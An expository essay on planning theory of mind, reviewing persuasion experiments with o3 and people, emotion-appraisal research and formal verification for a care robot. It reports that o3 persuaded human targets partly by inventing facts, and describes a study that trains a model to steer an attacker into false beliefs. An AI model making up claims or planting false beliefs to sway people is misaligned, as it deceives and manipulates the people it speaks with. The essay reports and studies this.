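Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that changing someone's mind requires causal knowledge that predicting their behaviour does not. In their example, Harold saw a Lebanese food truck in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north for lunch. She might know that seeing the truck there caused him to believe it is still there, and that he will act on this belief because he wants Lebanese food. But she might only have noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck. In that case she has a *predictive model*, which records correlations but not causes.

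The difference matters once Grace wants Harold to find the truck. Suppose he uses the south door of the building only when the truck is in the south car park. Using the south door then predicts very well where he will go, but urging him to use it would fail, because he would walk out, turn round and head north. With a *causal model*, Grace can see that his belief sends him north, so she tells him to look out of the south window.

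A causal model also lets her find plans that she has never seen work. If she doesn't want their colleague Luke to learn where the truck is, she can announce that there are free T-shirts in the south car park. Both men will believe her, but only Harold will go, because only he wants a T-shirt.

People can also influence each other by *habit*, repeating whatever has worked before. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may use it more often without considering why he likes it. Ho and colleagues suspect that habits account for much of our everyday influence on others, and that people plan mainly when they have a new goal or face a new constraint.

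Planning theory of mind depends on a causal model, but it is hard to detect from behavior alone because a habit can produce the same result. One open question that Ho and colleagues list is how to tell whether a successful persuader has used a causal model or a habit.

### What a false-belief quiz can't show

Language models have answered versions of the Sally-Anne question correctly for several years. But the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without any reference to beliefs. Answering the question also doesn't require the model to change what Sally thinks.

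*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a model arrives at its answers, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. A later group retrieves the answer. The same two groups perform these functions when the question is about an out-of-date photograph, which involves nobody's point of view. A correct answer about Sally is therefore poor evidence of any ability specific to reasoning about minds. The result doesn't prove that the model lacks a theory of mind, because people may also use general-purpose machinery to think about beliefs.

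### A game in which the wrong fact backfires

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test for planning directly. A persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five.

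One of the game's topics is a school's lunch menu. The table below applies the sample round from the game's instructions to it, with the facts that the target doesn't know in italics:

| Proposal | Cost | Choice of meals | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lower | *less* | *better* |
| B | lower | no change | *better* |
| C | *higher* | more | better |

Suppose the target wants low costs, plenty of choice and better animal welfare. It adds a point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each effect it dislikes, counting only what it knows. The persuader wants it to choose A:

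| What the target knows | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Also that A is better for animals | 2 | 1 | 2 | C, because it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
| Also that C costs more | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |

The persuader therefore has to reveal exactly the right two facts, and these depend on the target. The remark about animals would achieve nothing with a target who didn't care about them. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, so one well-chosen message is enough, whereas in the *hidden* condition the persuader has to ask about these.

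Disclosing facts at random rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader discloses *n* facts at random, with possible repeats, the chance of success is:

```
P(success) = (7/9)^n × [ 1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n ]
```

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both necessary facts are then disclosed. The result is highest, at 7.5 per cent, for six disclosures.

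### Three kinds of target

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used the game to compare people with o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that reasons at length before it answers. They ran three experiments, each with a more lifelike target than the last. The figures show how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

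| Target | Mental states | o3 | People | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | hidden | 6% | 29% | yes |
| Rational bot | revealed | 65% | 22% | yes |
| Person playing a role | hidden | 51% | 34% | no |
| Person playing a role | revealed | 66% | 35% | yes |
| Person with their own values | hidden | 43% | 37% | no |
| Person with their own values | revealed | 94% | 54% | yes |

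The rational bot follows the scoring rule above. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing about itself and accepts every statement as true. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorts the persuader's messages into questions and disclosures, and a script produces the replies. Each figure for the bot comes from about 200 games, and the figures for people come from the 124 participants in the 2025 study.

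When the bot's mental states were hidden, people asked more and disclosed less than o3 did. People made an average of 6.1 enquiries per game about what the bot knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 made 4.7 enquiries and revealed 5.3 facts. In one published game, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 didn't ask whether the bot saw these as advantages until its fourth message.

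People were not especially good at the game either, though their results ranged from never succeeding to winning every time. They did no better when they could see the target bot's mental states, perhaps because up to 17 pieces of information is a lot to keep in mind. o3 handled this revealed condition easily. It had much the same information as a cognitive planner, a written record of the target's beliefs and desires, and could usually work out which facts would change the target's choice.

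### People in the bot's place

For the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people as persuaders and targets. They assigned each target a set of values and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. They excluded 182 games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values, leaving 184 games.

With mental states hidden, o3 now succeeded in about half of its games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that, after the same disclosures, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 per cent of hidden-condition games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So most of these successes came from something other than supplying the right two facts.

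The targets made the same choice as the bot in 61 per cent of games, an equally good one in 20 per cent, and a better one, judged by all nine facts, in the remaining 19 per cent, so they had not simply made mistakes. Sometimes one proposal suited both players better than the target's first choice, and people were more willing than the bot to switch when two options looked equally good.

In the third experiment, 79 people took part. The targets kept their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey, so a persuader could now succeed by changing what the target cared about as well as what the target knew. When o3 could see the target's survey answers, it won 17 of 18 games.

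That figure should be treated with caution because the researchers excluded the three quarters of o3's completed games in which the targets' first choices didn't match their survey answers. When the researchers put those games back, o3 still did significantly better than people in the revealed condition, and its lead in the hidden condition became significant too. However, the difference between o3's results in the two conditions was no longer significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as other people do, but weak evidence about how much o3 gains from knowing their views.

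### Persuasion without planning, or planning without asking

Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed without planning theory of mind. They think human persuaders use a causal model of the target to work out what they still need to find out, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive messages, which fail against the bot but work on people. Human targets are more cooperative than the bot and often volunteer what they know and want, so a persuader has less need to ask. They also respond to rhetoric, which does not affect the bot.

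One explanation the paper considers is that o3 persuades people by giving them a large volume of information, but its results give this little support. o3's advantage remained in a statistical model of the second experiment that controlled for message length and the number of different facts disclosed. In that model, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of facts made no significant difference.

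The published conversations suggest that o3 may also have persuaded people by making up details. In a game about ocean energy, it told a target that its proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent and that 2 per cent of the revenue from power sales would go to local towns. The game specifies only whether each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, so o3 had invented both details. A human target has no way to check them, while the bot ignores anything outside the nine facts. One conversation can't show how much such inventions contributed, but persuading people this way requires no knowledge of the listener.

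Moore and colleagues also concede that the results against the bot have other explanations:

- o3 may be weak at planning over several steps, or at keeping track of what it has yet to learn, whether or not a mind is involved.
- The bot may be an unnatural partner for a model that learned from cooperative human conversation.
- GPT-4o may have misread some messages. In a check of 74 messages, it agreed with a human rater on 89 per cent of the labels for disclosures and 95 per cent of those for questions.

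The 2025 study gives some support to the first two. Its main model, o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, also did badly when the bot's mental states were hidden, but had a 78 per cent success rate when they were revealed. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences did not raise its success rate in the hidden condition. But it succeeded in 60 per cent of games after seeing one example of a well-played game, and in 80 per cent when it had to choose its moves from a fixed menu of questions and disclosures. Each of these figures comes from only 20 games, but the improvement is large.

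So o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, but it rarely asked unprompted. Moore and colleagues treat this as evidence that it doesn't model other agents as people do, because anyone with an accurate model of the target would know what to find out. This inference is debatable. A salesman may know that customers want different things and still fail to ask questions out of habit, and training could give a language model a similar habit.

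The experiments show that an agent can change a cooperative person's choices without an explicit model of them. But when the other party volunteers nothing and mentioning the wrong fact backfires, the agent has to keep track of what it still needs to know, which o3 did not do reliably. Moore and colleagues expect people to be better than language models at persuading humans who think carefully about each argument, but they have not tested this.

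### Newer models

o3 is now an old model, and two studies from 2026 tested later ones on related tasks. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, removed conversation altogether. They gave language models a list of beliefs to produce in fictional characters, and the models had to do this by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving objects. For example, to make Ana wrongly believe that her pills are in the drawer, a model can put them there while she is watching, send her out and then move them to the cabinet. Harder tasks included second-order beliefs or combined up to three goals.

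They also turned each task into a quiz, with a story in which the goals come about and questions about who believes what. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the paper's counts:

| Model | Passed the quiz | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
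| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best quiz score of the four models but the worst planning score, which confirms that a quiz is a poor guide to planning. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 74 tasks, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but failed the corresponding quiz. Its results also varied more across settings, such as a hotel or a hospital, than the humans' results did.

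GPT-5's success shows that a language model can plan several steps to bring about a belief without a separate planner. But the task resembles MindGames with the mental states revealed, because the model knows what every character has seen. The characters also go wherever the model sends them, regardless of their desires. A simple rule about who saw what is enough to work out their beliefs, as in the epistemic planners that record each person's observations.

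Language models still seem to be weak at asking for information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how they manage private and shared information when several of them interact. On its score for seeking the right information, people averaged 0.78 and the best model set-up, GPT-5 with an add-on called ToM-Coach, averaged 0.32. The human figure comes from five scenarios with three participants each, and another language model did the scoring. Still, the gap is in the same skill as in MindGames.

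GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so neither study shows whether the gap persists in models released in 2026. One worked example helped o1-preview so much that further training could plausibly have closed the gap. A good test would be to rerun the hidden condition against the rational bot with the original instructions.

### Training on simulated feelings and beliefs

One way to make a language model more sensitive to people is to train it on simulated users whose mental states a program tracks. *RLVER* (2025) describes such a method for empathy. A simulated user has an emotion score between 0 and 100, which the simulator updates after every reply from the model. The reward for the whole conversation depends on the last score:

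```
reward = final emotion score / 100
```

If the user's score starts at 50, drops to 30 after a clumsy reply and ends at 80, the reward is 0.8. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that led to high rewards. The usual alternative is a second neural network that judges the conversation, but the model can learn to exploit that network's quirks. *RLVER* uses scores from the simulator's fixed procedure because they are easier to inspect.

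The reward depends only on the user's score at the end of the conversation. A conversation that keeps her at 80 throughout earns the same reward as one that makes her miserable and then comforts her until she is back at 80. A designer who wants to treat these differently could reward the average score or penalise large drops, much as the hedonic rules in C-MT forbid certain intermediate steps.

The simulator keeps an explicit record of the user's feelings, but the trained model doesn't receive it. Ho and colleagues say habits form through learning from rewards alone, so the model may simply learn that certain phrases work, as Grace did with Harold's smile. It may also develop a causal model inside its network, but we can't tell from a rising reward which has happened. Either way, it learns what pleases simulated users, who may differ from Ana.

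*Playing Along* (2026) instead trains a model to influence beliefs. The model has to protect a piece of information from an attacker who tries to extract it through conversation. Refusing outright would lose the attacker's trust, so the model pretends to cooperate while steering the attacker's beliefs away from the truth. To do this well, it has to keep track of what the attacker suspects. This is closer to planning theory of mind than cheering someone up is, since a stock phrase that misleads one attacker may confirm another's guess. But the training rewards the model for creating false beliefs, and few people would want a care robot to do that.

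### Letting a language model write the model

Another way is to have the language model write down an explicit model of the person and leave the reasoning to a different program. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, built a system of this kind called LIRAS. It takes a written description of a situation and a series of pictures of someone acting in it, and proceeds in four steps:

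1. A language model turns the description into a planning domain, with objects, properties and actions in the same style as the MOVE operator.
2. It also writes a model of the person: the goals and beliefs they might have, what their actions cost them, and what they can see.
3. The same language model, which can also process images, converts the pictures into states, from which the system works out the person's actions.
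4. An inference program calculates which goals, beliefs and costs best explain those actions.

The last step assumes that people usually do what serves their goals, given their beliefs:

```
P(action | mental state, situation) is proportional to exp(Q)

where Q is the expected utility of the action
for someone in that mental state
```

Suppose Ana wants a pill and the robot doesn't know whether she thinks the pills are in the drawer or the cabinet. Let Q be 2 for going to the place where she believes the pills are and 0 for going to the other. She then goes to the drawer with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent, if she believes the pills are there, and 12 per cent if she believes they are in the cabinet. If the robot initially considers both beliefs equally likely and then sees Ana walk to the drawer, it becomes 88 per cent sure that she believes the pills are there.

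Baker and colleagues proposed this kind of inference, but their models and similar ones usually required a researcher to write the goals, beliefs and actions by hand for each situation. LIRAS produces them from the same instructions that human participants read. Ying and colleagues tested it on 235 visual scenes. In 78, a student walks across a campus looking for a food truck, and the task is to infer what the student wants and believes. Another 47 show an astronaut choosing a route across different kinds of ground. The remaining 110 are mazes with locked doors, some with unusual rules, such as keys that open only doors of a different colour.

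How likely the student is to want Lebanese food has no correct answer, so Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS's ratings with people's. For the mazes, they recruited 20 people for each of five versions. LIRAS agreed with human judgements better than the alternatives in every domain, even though it used a fairly small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the alternatives included o3.

In another test, Gemini wrote the same explicit models but answered the questions itself instead of using the inference program, and the results were significantly worse. This suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the calculation to a program designed for it.

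LIRAS infers mental states but doesn't plan to change them. A planner could use its output, because the written model includes how a person's beliefs change with what they see. The robot could then predict how Ana's beliefs would change if it opened the cabinet in front of her. To plan a remark, it would also need a rule for how she responds to what she hears, which LIRAS doesn't have.

It would also inherit the assumption that Ana is roughly rational. This suits a maze, but a similar assumption failed badly in MindGames. In the second experiment, with mental states hidden, the rational bot's rule predicted success in 2 per cent of games, whereas human persuaders succeeded in 34 per cent and o3 in 51 per cent. A planner using this rule would have rejected most of the conversations that worked. A better rule for ties would narrow the gap, but the planner would still miss any success that came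 from rhetoric or a change in the target's values.

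## How well the models predict real people

When people took the rational bot's place in MindGames, they made the same choice as the bot in 61 per cent of games. Random choices among the three proposals would have matched in about 33 per cent, so the bot's rule about beliefs and desires predicts people better than chance, but a planner that relied on it would have been wrong in 39 per cent of games.

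Every method of planning over a mind relies on some rule of this kind, and psychologists have tested the rules about emotion most thoroughly.

### Roseman's own tests

C-MT's table of emotions derives from the theory of Ira Roseman, who first tested it by asking participants to read short stories and rate how the protagonist felt. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990) point out in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* that such a test measures the emotions readers infer, and that they might have reacted quite differently if the event had happened to them.

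They therefore asked 161 students about real experiences. Each student wrote about two occasions on which they had felt a given emotion, identified the event that caused it, and answered 44 questions about how they had seen that event. The study covered 16 emotions, so only about ten people described each emotion in each of the two rounds. The researchers then checked whether the answers followed the patterns that the theory predicts:

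| Appraisal | Rounds in which it followed the prediction |
|---|---|
| Whether the event suits the person's motives | Both |
| Whether the person is seeking a reward or avoiding a punishment | Both |
| Who or what caused the event | Both |
| How certain the outcome is | First only |
| Whether the person deserved a good or a bad outcome | First only |
| How powerful the person feels | Neither |

The appraisal that best distinguished the emotions was whether the event suited the person's motives. This is the least surprising result, because it mainly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The result for power matters more to a planner. The theory predicted that people who feel weak become sad or afraid, while people who feel strong become frustrated or angry, but appraisals of power did not distinguish the emotions this way. Poor measurement is an unlikely explanation, since answers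 to the questions about power were more consistent with each other than answers to the questions about certainty.

Roseman's 1996 theory, which C-MT uses, replaces power with control potential. In a further study of 182 people's memories, control potential did help to distinguish emotions. The 1996 theory has seven appraisals, and *Test of Understanding Emotions* uses them to describe 42 situations, three for each of 14 emotions. Readers chose the predicted emotion for some situations but not others. C-MT has only four appraisals and no counterpart for unexpectedness, probability or the type of problem, so evidence for Roseman's theory only partly supports C-MT.

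Memories also can't establish whether appraisals cause emotions. A student who remembers being angry may decide afterwards that somebody was to blame. Roseman's later experiment, *Appraisals cause experienced emotions* (2004), manipulated two appraisals and measured what participants then felt. Events that served a pleasant goal led to joy, or to hope if the outcome was uncertain. Events that served the goal of avoiding pain led to relief if they were certain to occur. Other predicted effects did not appear. The experiment is good evidence that appraisals can cause emotions, but the three emotions it covers are pleasant, and a care robot will mostly need to predict fear, anger and distress.

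### Which links a planner can rely on

*Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined 2,634 results from 309 studies. Seventy-five per cent of the links that earlier theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. At that correlation, differences in one appraisal account for about 11 per cent of the differences in an emotion.

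The table below gives eight links between appraisals and emotions from the supplement to the same study. The last two columns are rough calculations from Yeo and Ong's figures. One shows how often a planner would correctly guess, from the appraisal alone, whether a person feels more or less of the emotion than the average person, where chance would give 50%. The other shows the range in which the true correlation would probably lie in a new setting.

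| Link | Studies | Correlation | Correct guesses | Range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation serves the person's goals: joy | 12 | 0.56 | 69% | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| Threat: fear | 25 | 0.47 | 66% | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Blaming oneself: guilt | 21 | 0.41 | 63% | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Blaming someone else: anger | 49 | 0.37 | 62% | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Control over the situation: fear | 18 | −0.30 | 60% | −0.6 to 0.0 |
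| Understanding the situation: anxiety | 6 | −0.30 | 60% | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Control over the situation: anger | 30 | −0.12 | 54% | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Situation serves the person's goals: fear | 8 | −0.11 | 54% | −0.5 to 0.3 |

Several appraisals together should predict emotions better than any one of them. But participants in many of these studies rated both their appraisals and their emotions, which can make the two look more closely related than they are. Yeo and Ong also included 251 reports but had to leave out 420 that did not give enough statistics.

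A planner can use the first four links as probabilities, but they are far too weak to serve as laws like those in C-MT, which equate an emotion with a combination of appraisals. The link between understanding and anxiety is no stronger, but it varies much less between studies, though there are only six. This gives some support for having a robot explain to Ana what has happened to her pills. The link between understanding and anger was not significant, so the explanation may make her less anxious without making her less angry.

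A planner has to predict what happens when it changes an appraisal, and a correlation doesn't establish that. Yeo and Ong compared experiments with correlational studies. The two kinds of study did not differ significantly on the links between blame and anger, threat and fear, or control and fear. But in 26 correlational studies, people who felt more in control were less angry (a correlation of −0.19), while in four experiments they were angrier (about +0.28).

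Roseman associates anger with a feeling of strength, which matches the results of the experiments but not the surveys. This may be because people who generally have more control over their lives have less to be angry about, while someone who has just been wronged gets angrier if they feel able to do something about it. A robot that learned from surveys might try to calm Ana by giving her more control, which could make her angrier.

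Even the experiments need careful interpretation. Some studies in the collection, including Garg and Lerner (2013), induced an emotion and then measured appraisals, which is the opposite of what a planner does.

Only one of the six steps in C-MT's plan from fear to hope is necessary, and it makes the person's goal seem attainable. Across these studies, that appraisal is clearly related to hope (a correlation of 0.37 in the correlational studies), but its link with fear is weak and not significant. So the step may give Ana hope without making her less afraid. Control is more closely related to fear, but the plan leaves it as low as it was at the start.

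### Angry without anyone to blame

In C-MT, a person can't be angry unless four appraisals each have a particular value. In *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues tested whether any component of anger is necessary. They asked people to describe unpleasant situations in which one component was either present or absent. For example, one group described situations in which someone else was responsible, and another described situations in which nobody else was. The participants then reported what they had felt.

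The researchers measured how close each ingredient came to being necessary:

```
necessity = P(ingredient | anger) − P(ingredient)
            -------------------------------------
                     1 − P(ingredient)
```

The result is 1 if anger never occurs without the ingredient, and 0 if the ingredient is no more common when people are angry than when they are not. Suppose somebody else was to blame in 50 per cent of all situations and in 70 per cent of those that made people angry. The necessity of blame would then be (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A similar formula measures sufficiency, which is how far the ingredient guarantees anger.

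In the first study, with 110 school pupils and 305 situations, both measures generally stayed below 0.4. One pupil was angry when friends picked a quarrel with her ex-boyfriend at a party, although she had not been frustrated herself. Another, whose friend bullied their teammates, felt embarrassed rather than angry.

The second study, with 100 university students, used more standard wording for the ingredients and let people describe their emotions freely before they saw a list. As in the first study, blaming someone else and feeling unfairly treated were associated with anger, control was not, and no ingredient was necessary or sufficient for anger.

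Errors in people's reports would lower these values, so the true values may be higher. But if anger were a fixed combination, each part would be necessary, with a value near 1. Kuppens and colleagues conclude that appraisals and emotions usually occur together but don't have to. This fits a probabilistic model much better than one with exact definitions.

A planner also has to predict how one person changes from hour to hour, but most of this research compares different people. *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life* (Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues, 2008) is closer to what a planner needs, because its 33 participants recorded their appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks. The links between appraisals and emotions that theory predicts were stronger than the other links. A robot that lived with Ana could collect similar data about just her.

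Constructionist theories raise the deeper objection that there is no fixed state of fear for appraisals to produce. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, people construct an emotion when they use learned concepts to interpret their sensations in a particular situation. Fears of heights, spiders and social encounters therefore have different features, and experience and culture add further variation. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, discuss a proposal to limit this theory to feelings and leave the bodily side of emotion to a theory of basic emotions.

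*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a brain-imaging study that had matched brain patterns to 34 categories of emotion. The original analysis related individual brain patterns to average ratings from a group. The reanalysis made fewer assumptions about how the data would vary. It did not find the reported matches, but it did find large differences between individuals.

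This is evidence against a fixed brain pattern for each emotion, but appraisals may still predict what people feel, and the links with threat and blame are hard to dismiss. A planner doesn't need to settle the dispute. If "fear" covers many different states, an action that reduces fear on average may not reduce Ana's fear of missing a dose. The robot would do better to predict something more specific, such as whether she will stop searching once she hears where the pills are.

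### What observers expect and what people feel

Researchers can check a prediction that Ana is afraid by asking her, or by asking other people how someone in her position would feel. They often ask other people because it is easier, but this tests whether the prediction matches those people's judgments rather than what Ana says she feels.

In 2023, Sean Dae Houlihan and co-authors published a model that predicts observers' judgements of players' emotions in a game with real money at stake. Two players secretly choose to split a pot or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers learned what the players had done and judged how strongly a player would feel each of 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy.

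The model works in three stages:

1. It infers from the player's choice what they probably wanted and what they expected the other player to do. Besides money, the possible motives include fairness and a good reputation.
2. It compares the outcome with these wishes and expectations, which gives a set of appraisals.
3. It converts the appraisals into the 20 emotions, using weights that it has learned from observers' judgements.

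A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the second stage works. Suppose the pot is £10,000 and a player splits, thinking there is an 80 per cent chance that the other player will split too. She expects £4,000 on average. If the other player steals, she gets nothing, which is £4,000 less than she expected. A player who had put the chance at 20 per cent would get only £1,000 less than she expected, so she would have less reason to be disappointed.

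The model closely matched the observers' judgements. A version based only on money did worse, because observers took fairness and reputation into account for nearly every emotion. This is an impressive account of how people reason about each other's feelings, but it predicts observers' judgements rather than the feelings themselves. If observers wrongly expect thieves to feel guilty, a model that matches them perfectly will be wrong too.

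In 2024 Kanishk Gandhi and co-authors tested GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 567 people on questions about 1,280 short scenarios. The models agreed with people's answers about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. In some conditions they predicted the most common human answer better than the average participant did. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and co-authors gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies.

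These models are now old, so a current one can almost certainly predict how most people would expect Ana to feel. That is useful on the first day, when the robot knows nothing about her. But most observers might expect a woman who can't find her medicine to be frightened, while Ana is only annoyed because she has a spare packet in her handbag. Only evidence from Ana herself would correct this error, because a model that matched observers more closely would still predict fear.

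The studies of real experience also have a weakness, because they treat people's reports of their feelings as accurate. These reports can be wrong, particularly when given weeks later, but they at least come from the person whose feelings the planner is trying to predict.

### How far people reason, and what they take in

Researchers use experiments with games to estimate how many steps of "she thinks that I think" people use. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who assumes that the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way picks 22. If everyone reasoned without limit and expected the same of the others, they would all pick 0.

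Rosemarie Nagel reported in 1995 that many players' first choices were near 33 and 22, and that few players reasoned further. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fitted the results of many different games. This low average agrees with the shallow nesting in recorded dialogues.

A player who reasons only a few steps ahead may be capable of more. Someone who could reason five steps ahead should still pick a number around 22 if she thinks the others will stop after one. A robot therefore gains little from modelling Ana's reasoning to great depth, but it shouldn't assume everyone stops at the same level.

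People also overlook things that happen in front of them, as the gorilla experiment showed. Belardinelli and Bolander cite research showing that people commonly believe they would notice much more than they do. Asking people what they would notice is therefore of limited use. For example, Ana may sincerely but wrongly say that she would have seen the robot move her pills.

When people do take in a statement, they often accept it only in part. In experiments on advice, participants estimate a quantity, hear someone else's estimate, and may then revise their own. The usual measure is how far they move:

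```
weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)
                   ---------------------------------
                      (advice − first estimate)
```

If Ana thinks the walk to the pharmacy takes 10 minutes, the robot says 20, and she settles on 13, she has given the robot's advice a weight of 0.3. In experiments that measure this weight, the average is typically below one half, so people give their own first opinion more weight than the advice. A cognitive planner that records "Ana believes it takes 20 minutes" would overestimate the effect of its remark.

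This finding may not apply to every kind of statement. Ana isn't especially attached to her belief about the drawer, and she can check the cabinet in a few seconds. She is more likely to resist when the robot tells her how much exercise she needs, which is the kind of claim cognitive planners have to convey.

### Why six steps are harder than one

Recognising an emotion is easier than planning to change one. The robot can use Ana's face, voice and words to recognise that she is upset. When it chooses a remark, it has to predict her reaction to each one it considers, including those it won't make, before she has reacted to any of them. For a longer plan, it must also predict what state of mind the first step will leave her in and how she will then respond to the second.

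Suppose a plan works only if Ana reacts as predicted at every step. If the model is right with probability *p* at each step, and being right at one step is independent of being right at the others, a plan of six steps succeeds with probability *p*⁶:

| Accuracy at each step | Chance that all six predictions are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 66% | 8% |

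The last row uses the accuracy of guessing fear from threat alone. By this calculation, the unnecessary steps in C-MT's plan from fear to hope make it less likely to work. With 90 per cent accuracy at each step, a one-step plan would work nine times out of ten, but the six-step plan would work only about half the time.

The independence assumption is rarely quite true. Suppose the model is always right about nine people in ten and always wrong about the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the six-step plan now succeeds for 90 per cent of people rather than 53. Errors can also make later errors more likely. If the robot's first remark offends Ana, the model's next five predictions start from a state of mind that she isn't in, and the chance of success is lower than in the table. Some plans can also succeed despite a wrong prediction, because the goal doesn't depend on every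 step.

The robot can avoid much of this by planning a short way ahead, watching how Ana reacts and then planning again, as the program for motivational interviewing does. A wrong prediction then spoils one remark instead of a whole plan. But replanning helps only if the robot notices the error and can undo the damage. It can correct a misunderstanding about the drawer in a sentence, but it may need weeks to regain lost trust.

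Differences between people are harder to plan around. In the studies of blame and anger, the likely range of correlations ran from slightly below zero to 0.7, so a rule that predicts well in one group may be useless in another. The robot can learn Ana's habits, but the reactions it most needs to predict are fear and fury, which it will see only a few times a year.

Finally, a planner's actions change the conditions under which its data was collected. For example, a robot might learn from months of observation that Ana calms down when she hears where something is, but in all those cases she had mislaid it herself. The robot has no data on how she reacts when it explains that it has moved her pills. If she then starts checking the cabinet every evening, its data about where she looks for her pills will also be out of date.

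## What formal verification proves about effects on a mind

Formal verification establishes whether a precisely described system has a given property in every case the description allows. Engineers use it for computer chips and railway signals, whose behaviour largely follows from a design. A mind has no design to consult, so someone has to write the description first, and the proof applies to a real person only as far as that description is accurate. A planner that often misjudges a person can therefore still come with a proof that it will never frighten her, because the proof covers only the planner's model of her.

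### Checking every case

Suppose a model records where the pills are and where Ana thinks they are. The robot moves the pills only while she is out, and always tells her where they are now before she reaches the kitchen. In the model, telling her always gives her a true belief. The designer wants to verify that she never goes to an empty drawer. A verification program checks every trajectory the model permits, finds that her belief is true whenever she enters the kitchen, and reports that the property holds.

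The designer then changes one line, so that Ana might not hear what the robot says. The program now finds a counterexample: the robot moves the pills and tells her, she doesn't hear, and she opens the drawer. The proof no longer works, even though the robot and the real Ana haven't changed.

Checking trajectories one by one is impractical when they can be long. A common alternative is to prove an *invariant*, a property that holds in every state of every permitted trajectory. If the property holds at the start and no permitted step can break it, then it holds throughout trajectories of any length.

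To find a plan, a program needs only one trajectory that reaches the goal, but a safety guarantee must hold for all trajectories, so it is trivially true if there are none. In C-MT, the action language for mental states, contradictory rules can leave no permitted trajectory. "Ana ends up calm" and "Ana ends up frightened" then both hold in all trajectories. Similarly, in the logic of possible worlds, an announcement that left Ana with no possible worlds made her believe everything.

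Hardware engineers call this problem *vacuity*. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20 per cent of the properties they checked in the first verification runs of a new design were true for trivial reasons. These trivial results always pointed to a real mistake in the design, the property or the description of the design's surroundings.

### From answer sets back to trajectories

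Brännström and Nieves first prove that when C-MT is translated into a logic program, each permitted trajectory corresponds to an answer set of the program, and vice versa. They prove this one time step at a time, by showing that every fact in the next state has the same source in the trajectory and the answer set, such as an action, a law or the assumption that things stay as they are. If the theorem holds, a designer can trust the solver when it reports that no plan exists.

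The proof is incomplete because it covers only those "forbids to cause" laws that forbid a single fluent. When a law forbids several, the translated program is less restrictive than the formal definition, so some of its answer sets may match no permitted trajectory. The emotion model has no such laws.

### The 512 test runs

Brännström and Nieves tested their emotion model by asking the solver for a plan of six steps from each of the 16 named emotions to each of the 16. They did this once under hedonic rules, which favour pleasant emotions, and once under utilitarian rules, which favour useful ones. This makes 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 runs. The solver took between 0.009 and 0.046 seconds per run, and 0.012 seconds on average. The table shows the results that they describe in their summary:

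| The goal emotion is reachable from | Hedonic rules | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 emotions | Hope, joy, relief, liking, pride, guilt | Frustration |
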